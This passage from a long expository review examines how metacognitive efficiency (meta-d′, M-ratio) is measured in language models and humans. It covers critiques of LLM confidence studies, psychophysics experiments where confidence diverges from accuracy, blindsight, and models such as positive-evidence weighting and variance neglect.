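One task is not enough to characterise a model. Mistral's ratio fell from 0.90 on the phrases to 0.69 on the deleted words, although GPT-5's and DeepSeek's ratios did not differ significantly between tasks.

A second set of experiments examined the boundary. The prompt warned that one of the two answers would be risky if wrong, and the models gave no confidence ratings. In all three tasks, GPT-5 needed more evidence before choosing the risky answer, as Maya did when she became cautious. The other two models usually shifted in the same direction, though often by less. A model can therefore take uncertainty into account when choosing an answer, as well as when rating its confidence.

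These results do not show that the models have self-knowledge, because a model's ratings can separate right from wrong answers if it only recognises which questions are hard for everyone. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's difficulty estimates predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. An M-ratio near 1 could reflect this general knowledge, since the calculation does not distinguish between sources of confidence.

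### When token probability supplies both numbers

Cacioli applied the M-ratio to four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They answered 8,000 general-knowledge questions at seven temperatures, which makes 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log probability of the tokens in an answer. These are the main results, from 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
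|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.861 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.752 |

Mistral had the highest d′ and AUROC but the lowest M-ratio, and it was the only model whose M-ratio was reliably below 1. Gemma ranked last by AUROC but tied for first by M-ratio. Cacioli describes the AUROC and M-ratio rankings as fully inverted, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct was third in both. Cacioli also concludes that Mistral was the best at discriminating facts but the worst at monitoring itself.

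That conclusion is doubtful because the accuracy column shows that the model with the highest d′ answered the fewest questions correctly. This happens because of how the study calculates d′. Maya's d′ comes from her choices between two kinds of sentence. A trivia question has no such pair of categories, so Cacioli uses the model's correct and wrong answers instead. The calculation sorts all the answers into eight groups by token probability. It treats an answer in the upper four groups as if the model had judged it correct, and uses the distance from the middle as the strength of that judgement.

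This can be checked against the published figures. When Mistral's answers are ranked by token probability, the upper half contains 83% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones. Entering those shares into the formula for d′ gives 0.95 + 0.64, or about 1.60, which matches the reported value. The study's d′ therefore already measures metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well token probability separates right answers from wrong ones. It does not directly measure how much the model knows.

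As a result, the M-ratio here compares token probability with itself. If the token probabilities of correct and wrong answers formed two bell curves with the same spread, the ratio would be 1 for every model, however informative its confidence was. Departures from 1 reflect the shapes of the curves, and Mistral's had the most unequal spreads. In psychology, a low ratio would be evidence that a person knows more than their confidence reveals, but it isn't evidence of this for the models in this study.

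Cacioli defends the M-ratio by arguing that choosing a model by M-ratio gives the better one for a system that answers only when it is confident. If each model answers only the half of the questions on which its token probability is highest, Gemma gets 77% right and Mistral 71%. But on all the questions, Gemma gets 60% right and Mistral 43%. Selecting by confidence therefore raises Mistral's accuracy by 28 percentage points and Gemma's by 17. Gemma finishes ahead because its accuracy was higher to begin with. Mistral's confidence is the more useful for choosing which questions to answer, as the AUROC indicates.

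The ranking also changes with temperature. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.3, Gemma's M-ratio dropped from 1.05 to 0.86, the lowest of the four models, and Mistral's rose to 0.99. Differences between subjects were larger. Gemma's M-ratio was 0.81 in science and technology and 1.51 in geography, but each subject had so few questions that only one difference, between two of Mistral's subjects, was statistically reliable.

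### Round numbers and long reasoning

Asking for a rating separately from the answer, as Servajean and Servajean did, avoids this problem but introduces another. In Yuyang Dai's *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the study mentioned earlier, models mostly gave one of three round numbers. Its M-ratios ranged from 0.62 to 0.92. According to Liu, Gani and colleagues' survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Dai found that a 0–20 scale consistently improved metacognitive efficiency in leading models.

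In theory, using only a few numbers should not lower an M-ratio, as the simulation of an observer with four levels showed. One possible explanation is that the choice among round numbers is somewhat arbitrary, so a model may report 85 for one answer and 95 for another when the evidence is equally strong. Because the same model's measured self-knowledge can vary with the confidence scale, researchers who compare M-ratios across studies need to check that the studies collected confidence ratings in the same way.

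Liu and colleagues find that larger models have usually done better on measures of metacognition, but they have few data points, mostly from very small models or large ones of undisclosed size. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, do not follow this trend. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, a 2026 study by Ruixin Sha and colleagues of 17 models from five series, found that reasoning ability rose with size but metacognitive sensitivity did not. In some series, the smallest model had the highest sensitivity. The study's explanation is that long reasoning improves answers but makes them harder for the model to evaluate. Training small models on the reasoning of large ones gave them the same problem.

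Higher performance normally raises raw sensitivity, so the larger models should have had an advantage. Their lack of one is therefore more informative than an advantage would have been. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, all the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of question.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar mismatch using a measure other than d′. Twenty models answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Each model's score was its withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus its withdrawal rate for correct ones. The ranking by this score was roughly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. But five models kept nearly every answer, and a model that hardly ever withdraws will score close to zero even if it could tell which answers were doubtful. The score therefore depends on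 both self-knowledge and willingness to withdraw, much as Maya's raw accuracy depends on both her ability to tell sentences apart and the position of her boundary.

### How far the M-ratio can be trusted

Psychologists often assumed that the M-ratio was independent of task performance and of a person's habit of giving high or low ratings. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested the M-ratio and 16 other measures on six large datasets from perception experiments. Rahnev first checked that each measure responds to what it is supposed to measure, by lowering the confidence on a few correct answers by one point and raising it on a few wrong ones. Scores on all 17 measures got worse.

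The next tests compared scores from easy and hard trials, and scores from ratings recoded to be higher or lower. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviations, so 0 would be ideal. The last column shows how well a person's scores agreed between days, with 400 trials per score, where 1 would be ideal.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher ratings | Agreement between days |
|---|---|---|---|
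| AUROC | +2.29 | +0.51 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 | 0.71 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 | 0.47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 | 0.42 |

Dividing by d′ removes most of the effect of performance, whereas subtracting it overcorrects. The M-ratio also overcorrects slightly, so people score a little lower on easier tasks. GPT-5 performed best on the deleted-word task, so this would lower its ratio, but its ratio was still the highest. The effect of rating habits is a particular concern for language models, since a model that favours high numbers may get a higher ratio for that reason.

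The low agreement between days matters most to psychologists who treat metacognitive efficiency as a stable trait. Even with only 100 trials, people's scores on odd and even trials from the same experiment agreed closely (the correlation for the M-ratio was about 0.85), so the instability arises mainly between days. Rahnev suggests that AUROC and meta-d′ look more stable partly because they reflect task performance, which is fairly stable. This test used one dataset of 70 people.

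The M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small, because dividing by a small d′ magnifies any error in meta-d′. If an estimate of meta-d′ is off by 0.15, the ratio changes by 0.075 when d′ is 2 and by 0.5 when d′ is 0.3. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or accuracy of at least about 69%. Very high accuracy is also a problem because it leaves few wrong answers to analyse. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) treats its M-ratios as exploratory because the dataset was small, several results were near ceiling and the models used a narrow range of confidence. Leading models now do very well on many tests, so researchers may need harder questions before they can measure an M-ratio.

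Rahnev also warns against the usual reading of ratios below and above 1. A ratio can be low even when no evidence was lost. If Maya's standard for "very sure" drifts from one sentence to the next, her ratings become less consistent and her ratio falls, even though she still has all her evidence when she rates her confidence.

Mixing easy and hard questions can produce a high M-ratio. Suppose half of Maya's sentences are impossible to judge, with a d′ of 0, and half are very easy, with a d′ of 4. She gets 74% right overall, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.28, and an ideal observer with that d′ would have an AUROC of about 0.70. If Maya's confidence depends only on the distance from her boundary, her AUROC will be about 0.75, because nearly all her mistakes are on the impossible sentences, where she is also less confident on average. Her M-ratio is therefore above 1 although she has no extra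 information. Most tests of language models also mix easy and hard questions, as Servajean and Servajean's test probably did, so published ratios may be too high.

Some newer measures are based on an explicit model of how confidence goes wrong. Meta-noise estimates how much a person's confidence cutoffs vary from trial to trial. Meta-uncertainty estimates how unsure people are about the quality of their own evidence. Both let researchers analyse several difficulty levels together without the inflation in Maya's example. But people's scores on both were even less consistent between days than their M-ratios (0.29 and 0.21), and meta-uncertainty was also noisier than the other measures. Rahnev expects such measures to replace the M-ratio eventually, but found none that clearly outperformed it and recommends using the M-ratio with at least one other measure.

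Liu and colleagues also describe measures based on information theory, which make fewer assumptions about bell curves. One of them, meta-𝓘, measures how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. For the imaginary systems with 90% accuracy in the previous section, that uncertainty is 0.47 bits per answer. System A's constant 90% removes none of it, B's two levels remove 0.27 bits, and D's ratings of 99% and 100% remove all of it. The maximum meta-𝓘 still depends on accuracy, since a system that is right half the time has a full bit of uncertainty to remove. Researchers have therefore also proposed a relative version for comparing systems with different accuracy.

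## Experiments in which people are equally accurate but not equally confident

The M-ratio corrects for differences in performance after an experiment is over. Researchers can also design an experiment so that performance is nearly the same in two conditions, and then test whether confidence differs. This takes some ingenuity, because most changes that make a task easier, such as raising the contrast of a picture, make people both more accurate and more confident.

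### Stronger pictures that are no easier to judge

Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, varied people's confidence while keeping their accuracy equal, using gratings, which are patches of light and dark stripes. Twenty-four students saw two overlaid gratings for a thirtieth of a second, one tilted left and the other right, mixed with visual noise. They reported the tilt of the stronger grating and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The weaker grating had 35% of the stronger one's contrast in some displays and 70% in others. It was harder to tell which grating was stronger in the 70% displays, so the researchers used a program to strengthen both gratings relative to the noise in those displays, aiming for 84% accuracy on each kind. Each kind also had a more difficult version with fainter gratings.

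Average confidence was 2.42 for the strong displays and 2.17 for the weak ones, while average d′ was the same. The match was less exact within each level of difficulty, because d′ fell by 0.77 from the easy to the difficult version for the weak displays but by 0.47 for the strong ones. Since the averages were equal, d′ must have been about 0.15 lower for the strong displays than for the weak ones in the easy version, and about 0.15 higher in the difficult version. The gap in confidence did not differ reliably between the two versions, so these small mismatches probably don't explain the gap.

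The same researchers also tested moving dots, but doubling the number of dots raised d′ as well as confidence. They therefore excluded the participants with the largest differences in d′, 5 of 19 in one experiment and 8 of 22 in another. In the first of these experiments, the remaining confidence gap was only 0.04 points (2.44 against 2.40). The dot experiments are weaker evidence than the grating experiments because the researchers chose whom to exclude after seeing the results.

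In *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016) repeated the test on 15 people with a simpler display, a single grating in noise. Halving the contrast of both the grating and the noise lowered confidence but had no reliable effect on d′. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by nine to one over an effect of the size Koizumi and colleagues saw in one of their conditions. People answered about 31 milliseconds faster at the higher contrast, so the two displays were not equivalent in every way.

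The extra confidence did not help people use what they saw. Samaha and colleagues asked participants to remember the tilt of a grating for seven seconds. Participants did no better with the displays that made them more confident. In the experiments by Koizumi and colleagues, participants had to press a key or hold back depending on the grating they saw. Higher confidence did not improve their performance, although it made them somewhat more inclined to press.

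### Variable evidence

In Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, viewers judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Some of the dots moved together and the rest appeared at random. The strength of the common motion was constant in ordinary displays, but in "volatile" displays it varied randomly around the same average with every video frame, 75 times a second, so a weak drift to the right might briefly reverse.

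Three people watched each display for a fifth of a second. Volatile displays, which gave more variable evidence, made all three more confident, mainly when the motion was weak. A monkey showed the same tendency. On half of its trials it could take a smaller but certain reward instead of reporting a direction, and it chose the certain reward less often after volatile motion. Volatility had no clear effect on any individual's accuracy, but accuracy was slightly lower for volatile motion when the researchers pooled the data from all their tasks. Three people is a very small sample, though each completed many trials and the results agreed.

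In *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017) asked 20 people whether eight coloured shapes were, on average, more red or more blue. In one condition, the average was clearly red or blue but the individual colours varied widely. In the other, the colours were similar to each other but close to purple. People made fewer errors with the varied colours (11.9% against 14.9%), yet they were less confident, whether they were right or wrong.

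Participants also took about 30 milliseconds longer to respond to the varied colours, and people tend to be less sure of slow answers. But ten of the participants were equally fast in both conditions, and they were still less confident in their answers about the varied colours. Their error rates were 10.7% with varied colours and 15.4% with similar ones.

Rahnev lists two more results in this direction. Desender and colleagues (2018) also used coloured patches. Spence and colleagues (2016) used dots that all drifted roughly upwards and asked people whether the average direction leaned left or right. When the directions were more spread out and the average lean was larger to compensate, people were just as accurate but less confident. Variable evidence can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on the task. These results are exceptions, though, because confidence rises in most experiments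 that strengthen the whole display without favouring either answer.

### Unlikely options and the wording of the question

Options that hardly anyone chooses can also affect confidence. In a 2023 experiment by Comay and colleagues, which Rahnev describes, people picked the largest of two or three shapes. The third shape was so small that almost nobody chose it, and accuracy was the same with or without it. People were more confident when it was there, but only if the other two shapes were close in size.

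More options don't always have this effect. Xue and colleagues (2024) showed people dots in several colours and asked which colour was the most numerous. These two comparisons come from their experiments:

| Dots of each colour | More accurate | More confident |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60 or 100, 80, 30, 30, 30 | Five colours | Three colours |
| 98, 72, 72 or 98, 84, 48 | 98, 72, 72 | 98, 84, 48 |

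In both comparisons, people were more confident about the display on which they made more mistakes. The second comparison is the cleaner test because the number of options stays the same and only the dots change.

Confidence also depends on what people are looking for. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, 32 people compared two groups of dots and chose either the one with more dots or the one with fewer. Confidence rose with the difference between the groups in both tasks, as it should. But when there were more dots overall, people were more confident when choosing the larger group and less confident when choosing the smaller one.

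### Attention and peripheral vision

The evidence on attention is mixed. In an early experiment, Wilimzig and colleagues (2008) used a cue to draw people's attention to one of several striped patches. People judged the tilt of the attended patch more accurately but were no more confident. Rahnev cites two later studies in which attention raised confidence more than accuracy, and another in which it affected both about equally. In 2025, a large group of collaborating researchers with opposing views concluded that attention increases how clear things look more than it increases accuracy, but they did not measure confidence.

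Results for peripheral vision, the area away from where a person is looking, conflict in much the same way. *Deflating inflation* (Abid, 2019) describes experiments that seemed to show overconfidence there. In one, researchers raised the contrast of peripheral targets until people could detect them as well as central ones. People still reported seeing a target more often in the periphery, including when there was none, and feedback after every trial did not stop this. In another, people judged the tilt of a peripheral target less accurately when other shapes surrounded it, yet they were more confident in their wrong answers than when the target stood alone.

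Later studies disagree. Rahnev cites one that found no mismatch between accuracy and confidence at 10 to 40 degrees from the centre of gaze, one that found underconfidence, and a 2025 experiment on recognising scenes that found overconfidence again. The result may depend on the kind of picture and the task.

### Earlier trials and beliefs about one's ability

In all these experiments except the one on choosing more or fewer dots, the two conditions used different pictures or drew attention to different places. Someone could argue that people with equal scores were still seeing different things, and that their confidence reflected the difference. The argument is harder to make when confidence changes for the same picture because of something that happened earlier.

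Rahnev and colleagues (2015) found that when one trial was easy, people were more confident on the next trial too, although they were no more accurate. They called this effect "confidence leak" and found it even when the two trials involved different tasks. Others have since found that confidence leaks between perception and memory tasks, and that it leaks even when people are not asked to rate their confidence on the first task. It can also leak within a single trial. Spence and colleagues (2018) found that people were more confident in their judgments of a display's brightness when the direction of its motion was easier to judge.

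Mixing two tasks produces a larger difference in confidence. Weak evidence may justify high confidence in one task, while another requires much stronger evidence. People who do the tasks separately can set a suitable standard for each. In a 2021 experiment, Rahnev had people alternate between two such tasks. Their standards moved closer together, so they became less confident in the task where weak evidence was enough and more confident in the other. Confidence therefore differed greatly between conditions with the same accuracy and response times.

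People's beliefs about their own ability can change their confidence without changing their accuracy. Van Marcke and colleagues (2024) trained people on a task and told them at random that they were doing better or worse than others. In a later test, those told they were doing better were more confident than those told they were doing worse, but no more accurate. When the researchers instead varied the difficulty of the training and gave no false feedback, the groups again differed in confidence but not in accuracy on the later test.

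Expectations about difficulty can affect confidence even after they stop being correct. In an experiment by Boldt and colleagues in 2019, people learned, without being told, that some cues went with easy trials and others with hard ones. The researchers then reversed the pairings without warning. The original pairings continued to influence people's confidence but had no effect on their accuracy.

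Random assignment in the feedback experiment rules out the possibility that confident people already differed from the others in some way. Two people with the same score may therefore give different confidence ratings because one had an easier introduction to the task.

### Stimulating the brain

Researchers can also change brain activity directly. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the brain tissue beneath it. Rahnev and colleagues reported in 2012 that single pulses to the visual cortex, at the back of the head, lowered d′ but raised confidence. In a 2014 study of monkeys, Fetsch and colleagues used microstimulation, which passes a weak electric current through a fine electrode. When they stimulated areas of the visual cortex that respond to motion, the monkeys judged motion less accurately but with more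 confidence.

Both groups argued that stimulation had made the brain's visual signals noisier, but Zylberberg and colleagues point out that the groups had inferred this from behaviour. They designed their volatile displays partly to test the idea by adding noise through the eyes instead. Recordings from neurons in the same motion areas confirmed that volatility made the signals more variable but hardly changed their average.

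Stimulating the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has changed people's confidence without affecting their accuracy. Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) applied three pulses in quick succession to its upper outer part on each trial, and confidence fell. Xue and colleagues (2023) applied one pulse to the same site, and confidence rose whether the pulse came 200 or 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Researchers presume that three pulses suppress activity and one pulse excites it, which would explain the opposite results, but these experiments did not show this.

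Results from other prefrontal studies are less clear. Suppressing the area with repeated pulses before the task usually leaves average confidence and accuracy unchanged, but it often alters how closely the two go together from trial to trial. Stimulating areas that prepare movements can also affect confidence. In a 2015 study by Fleming and colleagues, pulses to the part of the premotor cortex that represented the unchosen response made people less confident in correct answers. Confidence may therefore depend on signals about the action as well as the picture.

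### Blindsight

The most famous example of performance separating from confidence is blindsight, which results from brain damage. Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1, and a person who loses part of V1 becomes blind in the corresponding part of the visual field. Some of these patients deny seeing anything there, but when researchers insist that they guess, they can point to an object or tell its colour, tilt or direction of motion better than chance.

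Researchers distinguish two types of blindsight. A patient with type 1 reports no awareness of any kind, while a patient with type 2 feels that something happened but denies seeing it. Patient GY, one of the most studied, reports being aware of fast movement and high-contrast targets in his blind field. Some researchers interpret this awareness as knowledge without visual experience, and others as weak vision. GY's descriptions have changed over the years, which makes the question harder to settle.

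In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey tried to avoid relying on such descriptions. GY judged whether a stimulus had appeared in his blind field and then bet a small or a large sum on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, but he bet the large sum on only about half of his correct answers. Because he won the sum when he was right and lost it when he was wrong, he would have earned more by always betting high. This suggests that he did not know how good his guesses were. But bets also depend on how willing a person is to take risks, so GY's low bets do not prove that he experienced nothing.

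A similar doubt applies to verbal reports. A patient who has a faint impression, quite unlike normal sight, may answer "no" when asked whether they saw something. Blindsight would then be degraded vision combined with cautious reporting. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested this with SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost her entire left V1 to a stroke. She judged features of patterns in her blind field. In the first test, she then reported whether she had perceived the feature or guessed. In the second, she rated the clarity of her visual experience on a four-level scale, from none to clear.

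| Feature | Trials called a guess | Accuracy of guesses | Trials rated "no experience" | Accuracy without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 99% | 57% | 40% | 55% |
| Colour | 99% | 60% | 42% | 50% |
| Contrast | 56% | 61% | 1% | Too few trials |
| Motion of stripes | 98% | 53% | 60% | 53% |
| Motion of a bar | 90% | 55% | 33% | 47% |

In the first test, SL's guesses were reliably better than chance, as in type 1 blindsight, for every feature except the motion of stripes. In the second, her guesses were never reliably better than chance when she reported no experience. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that she had conscious but degraded vision. An earlier test of another patient, GR, had suggested the same conclusion but had only 33 trials.

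The contrast results support this conclusion well. SL's overall accuracy was similar in the two tests, at about 67% and 72%, but the share of trials on which she denied any perception fell from 56% to 1%. She also rarely reported a glimpse when there was no stimulus, at least in the sessions on tilt, colour and the moving bar, so most of her glimpses in those sessions were probably responses to a stimulus.

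The other features are less convincing. For colour, SL was at chance in the second test even when she reported a glimpse. Her overall accuracy dropped from 60% to 51%, which a finer rating scale cannot explain. For tilt, she reported no experience on only about 126 trials, and with so few, even the 57% from the first test would not have been statistically reliable. SL was also asked to report different things in the two tests. Someone who glimpses a patch without making out its colour can truthfully report guessing the colour in one test and briefly glimpsing the patch in the other.

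There is also a philosophical objection to using confidence as evidence of experience. Abid argues that a person can have either without the other. Someone with their eyes shut may be certain of what is in front of them, and a student who has just read Descartes may doubt everything they see without seeing any less. If this is right, GY's bets and SL's reports of guessing show what the patients believed about their answers, but we need a further argument to infer what they experienced. Comparing accuracy with confidence requires only the patients' beliefs. GY performed well above chance without betting accordingly, whether or not he had some faint form of sight.

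### Looking for blindsight in healthy people

Many researchers think that healthy people can also identify things they are not aware of. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015) reports an informal survey in which 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it. It is hard to demonstrate because, again, people may be reporting cautiously. Someone who says "I didn't see it" may only mean that the picture was much fainter than others.

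Peters and Lau avoided the problem by having people compare two judgements. Nine observers saw two brief displays, each hidden between flashes of visual noise. One display contained a faint tilted grating and the other was blank. The observers judged the tilt in both and bet on whichever judgement they felt surer of. Since the blank display had no tilt, their judgement about it could only be a guess. An observer who could tell the tilt of the grating while feeling that they were guessing would judge it correctly more than half the time but bet on that judgement only half the time.

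As soon as people could tell the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the display with the grating more often than chance. Their bets were less accurate than their judgements of tilt. When they judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet correctly about 69% of the time. A simulated ideal observer fell short in the same way, because a bet depends on two noisy displays and a judgement of tilt on only one, so the shortfall isn't evidence that people lacked awareness. The result was similar when the researchers asked which display was more visible instead of asking for a bet.

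Some researchers think the brain can process emotional faces by routes that bypass conscious vision, so blindsight might be easier to find with faces than with gratings. Rajananda, Zhu and Peters (2020) therefore used faces in *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*. On each trial, 29 online participants saw one neutral face and one slightly happy or fearful face, labelled each as happy or fearful, and bet on one of their two answers. Accuracy was 50% for the faintest emotions, 61% and 70% at the next two levels, and 90% for the strongest. Whenever participants could identify the emotion, they could also bet sensibly on their answers.

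With nine observers and 29 online participants, these experiments could have missed a small effect, or one that appears only with other kinds of picture. The results also don't count against blindsight in patients, who have lost a brain area that healthy observers still use. They do suggest that it is at least very hard to make someone with an undamaged brain know something without having any idea that they know it. Koizumi and Samaha produced a milder effect, which psychologists call relative blindsight, in which participants did about equally well in two conditions but were less confident in one.

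### How common these effects are

Rahnev counts well over 50 studies from the past 15 years in which people's confidence in their perceptual judgements differed without a matching difference in accuracy. He nevertheless calls such effects rare in practice and often moderate in size. The number of studies mostly reflects how hard researchers have searched for ways to separate confidence from accuracy, since nearly every paper uses a different method. Some of the more unusual findings, such as that the physical effort needed to give an answer affects confidence, rest on one or a few papers, and independent researchers have not always replicated them.

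Confidence usually rises with accuracy, even in experiments that succeed in separating the two. In the first experiment by Koizumi and colleagues, students were more confident about the strong gratings, but also more confident about the easy displays than the difficult ones. In the experiment by Boldt and colleagues, people were less confident in the condition where they made fewer mistakes. Yet across the whole experiment, they were wrong on 3% of the answers they called "certainly correct" and 89% of those they called "certainly wrong".

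## Why equal accuracy can come with unequal confidence

If people based their confidence on the same evidence as their answers, and knew how reliable that evidence was, equal accuracy would come with equal confidence on average. The experiments in the previous section found exceptions, and psychologists disagree about why. Some think people ignore part of the evidence when they rate their confidence. Others think people use all of it but misjudge how noisy it is. In some experiments, people also seem to rely on cues that have little to do with the evidence.

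### Counting only the evidence for the chosen answer

Suppose someone has to say which of two circles contains more dots. The left circle seems to have about 105 dots and the right one about 95, so they choose the left. According to the positive evidence account, they base their confidence only on the 105 rather than on the difference of 10, because people rating their confidence consider the evidence for their choice and ignore the evidence for the alternative.

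This would explain why Koizumi and colleagues found higher confidence when both overlaid gratings were strong. Strengthening both doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which is stronger, but it does increase the evidence for whichever one a person picks. Rahnev writes that dozens of studies have confirmed this prediction, but warns against calling such displays "positive evidence", because other mechanisms could produce the same result.

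The account goes back to *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman, 2012). The study used reverse correlation, which compares small random fluctuations in noisy displays with people's responses. For example, when a display happens to contain slightly more rightward motion than usual, researchers can check whether people answer "right" more often and with more confidence. People's choices depended on the evidence for both options, but their confidence depended only on the evidence for the chosen option.

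*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2023) replicated the bias in four experiments. Supporting evidence affected confidence more than conflicting evidence did, and fluctuations about a fifth of a second into the display mattered most. But two models of a rational observer produced the same bias, one in which stronger signals are also noisier and one in which people direct their attention towards whatever is relevant to their goal. Reverse correlation is also limited because it measures fluctuations in the picture, and nobody knows exactly how the brain turns these into evidence.

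The positive-evidence account also predicts that a task can get easier while confidence gets less informative. Maniscalco, Peters and Lau tested this in 2016 by showing people two patches of visual noise and asking which one contained a grating. Suppose that gratings on the left always have the same contrast, while those on the right vary. Raising the contrast on the right makes the task easier, but people will then answer "left" by mistake only when the noise on the left looks enough like a grating to outweigh the strong one on the right. If confidence depends only on the evidence for the left, people will be very sure of these mistakes, and their confidence will separate right from wrong "left" answers less well.

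The experiment confirmed the prediction. As d′ rose, meta-d′ fell for one answer and rose for the other. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this crossover in a simulated brain circuit. One group of units tracked the evidence for each option separately, and another tracked the difference. The simulation matched people's results when confidence came from the first group but not the second.

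Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017) looked for the same rule in brain activity in *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*. Six epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains judged whether degraded pictures showed faces or houses. They gave their answer and their confidence (high or low) with a single button press, and were right 81% of the time. The researchers trained a program to measure how strongly each electrode's signal pointed to a face or a house, which gave them a separate estimate of the evidence for each. They could predict patients' answers better from the difference between the two estimates than from one kind of evidence alone. But including the evidence against the chosen answer did not improve their predictions of confidence.

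The recordings might have been too noisy to show an improvement, so Peters and colleagues estimated how well such noisy recordings could predict confidence if patients had used all the evidence. Predictions from the actual recordings reached this limit for accuracy but fell short of it for confidence. In a direct comparison, the positive evidence rule had a 72.8% probability of predicting confidence better than the difference did (chance would be 50%). With only six patients, this is suggestive rather than strong support for the rule.

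Peters and colleagues argue that ignoring half the evidence may suit life outside the laboratory, where people seldom have to decide between exactly two known options. They usually have to notice that something is there and recognise it, and they may have hardly any evidence for a particular alternative. Miyoshi and colleagues describe a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. Evidence for something that is present tends to vary more than evidence for something that is absent, and under those conditions ignoring half the evidence produces accurate confidence.

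### Where the positive evidence rule fails

Rahnev uses a simulation to show that the rule fails in a simple case. One circle has 100 dots and the other has either 80 or 99. The simulated observer's estimate of each circle's dot count has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 dots, and the observer chooses the circle that seems to have more dots. The last two columns show how often the observer reports high confidence under two rules.

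| Dots | Accuracy | Chosen circle seems to have over 110 | Difference seems to be over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 | 83% | 27% | 64% |
| 100 and 99 | 52% | 43% | 48% |

Under the positive evidence rule, the observer is more confident about the harder pair, even though it is almost guessing on that pair. With 100 and 99 dots, either circle may happen to look as if it has more than 110, so the chosen circle looks that full more often than it does in the easier pair. The rule ignores the other circle, which usually looks almost as full. If confidence is based on the difference between the circles, the observer is more confident about the easier pair. Xue and colleagues found in experiments that people are also less accurate and less confident when the numbers are close.

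A weaker version of the account, in which people underweight the contrary evidence rather than ignore it, could avoid this error. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, tested both versions against other models of confidence. They used data from 59 people judging whether a grid held more Xs or Os, 20 people judging the tilt of a grating at three contrasts, and 45 people judging the direction of moving dots at eight levels of difficulty. Their main score, the AIC, improves the better a model fits people's answers and ratings, but worsens with each adjustable parameter.

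| Model | Letters (12 models) | Gratings (14 models) | Moving dots (14 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive evidence only | 11th | 12th | 1st |
| Positive evidence gets extra weight | 5th | 7th | 4th |

The strict version dropped to second on the moving dots when the researchers added a new model, which combined features of two others. (Rahnev's later review gives its ranks as 12th, 11th and 2nd out of 13.)

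The uneven results probably arise because the strict model always predicts that easier displays make people more confident in both their correct and wrong answers. This happened with the moving dots, but when the gratings were easier to see, people became more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their wrong ones. The model also always produces an M-ratio of about 0.5, probably because it discards half the evidence, whereas people's ratios vary.

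None of the three datasets included conditions that differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The ranks therefore show how well each model describes ordinary confidence ratings, and are only indirect evidence about why confidence can differ when accuracy is the same.

### Failing to allow for extra noise

People may instead use all the evidence but fail to notice that it has become more variable. Rahnev and colleagues proposed this explanation, called variance neglect, in 2011.

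For example, a person might judge whether dots are drifting left or right. Negative evidence favours "left", positive evidence favours "right", and the boundary is at 0. On ordinary displays, the evidence averages −0.5 for leftward motion and +0.5 for rightward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. On stronger but more variable displays, the averages are −1 and +1 and the standard deviation is 2. The distance between the averages and the standard deviation have both doubled, so their ratio, d′, is the same. The person reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1.5 from the boundary in either direction.

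| Display | Averages | Standard deviation | Accuracy | High confidence | Accuracy when highly confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ±0.5 | 1 | 69% | 18% | 87% |
| Stronger and more variable | ±1 | 2 | 69% | 51% | 79% |
| More variable only | ±0.5 | 2 | 60% | 47% | 66% |

The person is equally accurate on the first two kinds of display but reports high confidence almost three times as often on the second. Someone who knew about the extra noise would double the cutoff to 3 for the second kind and report high confidence on 18% of those displays, the same as for the first.

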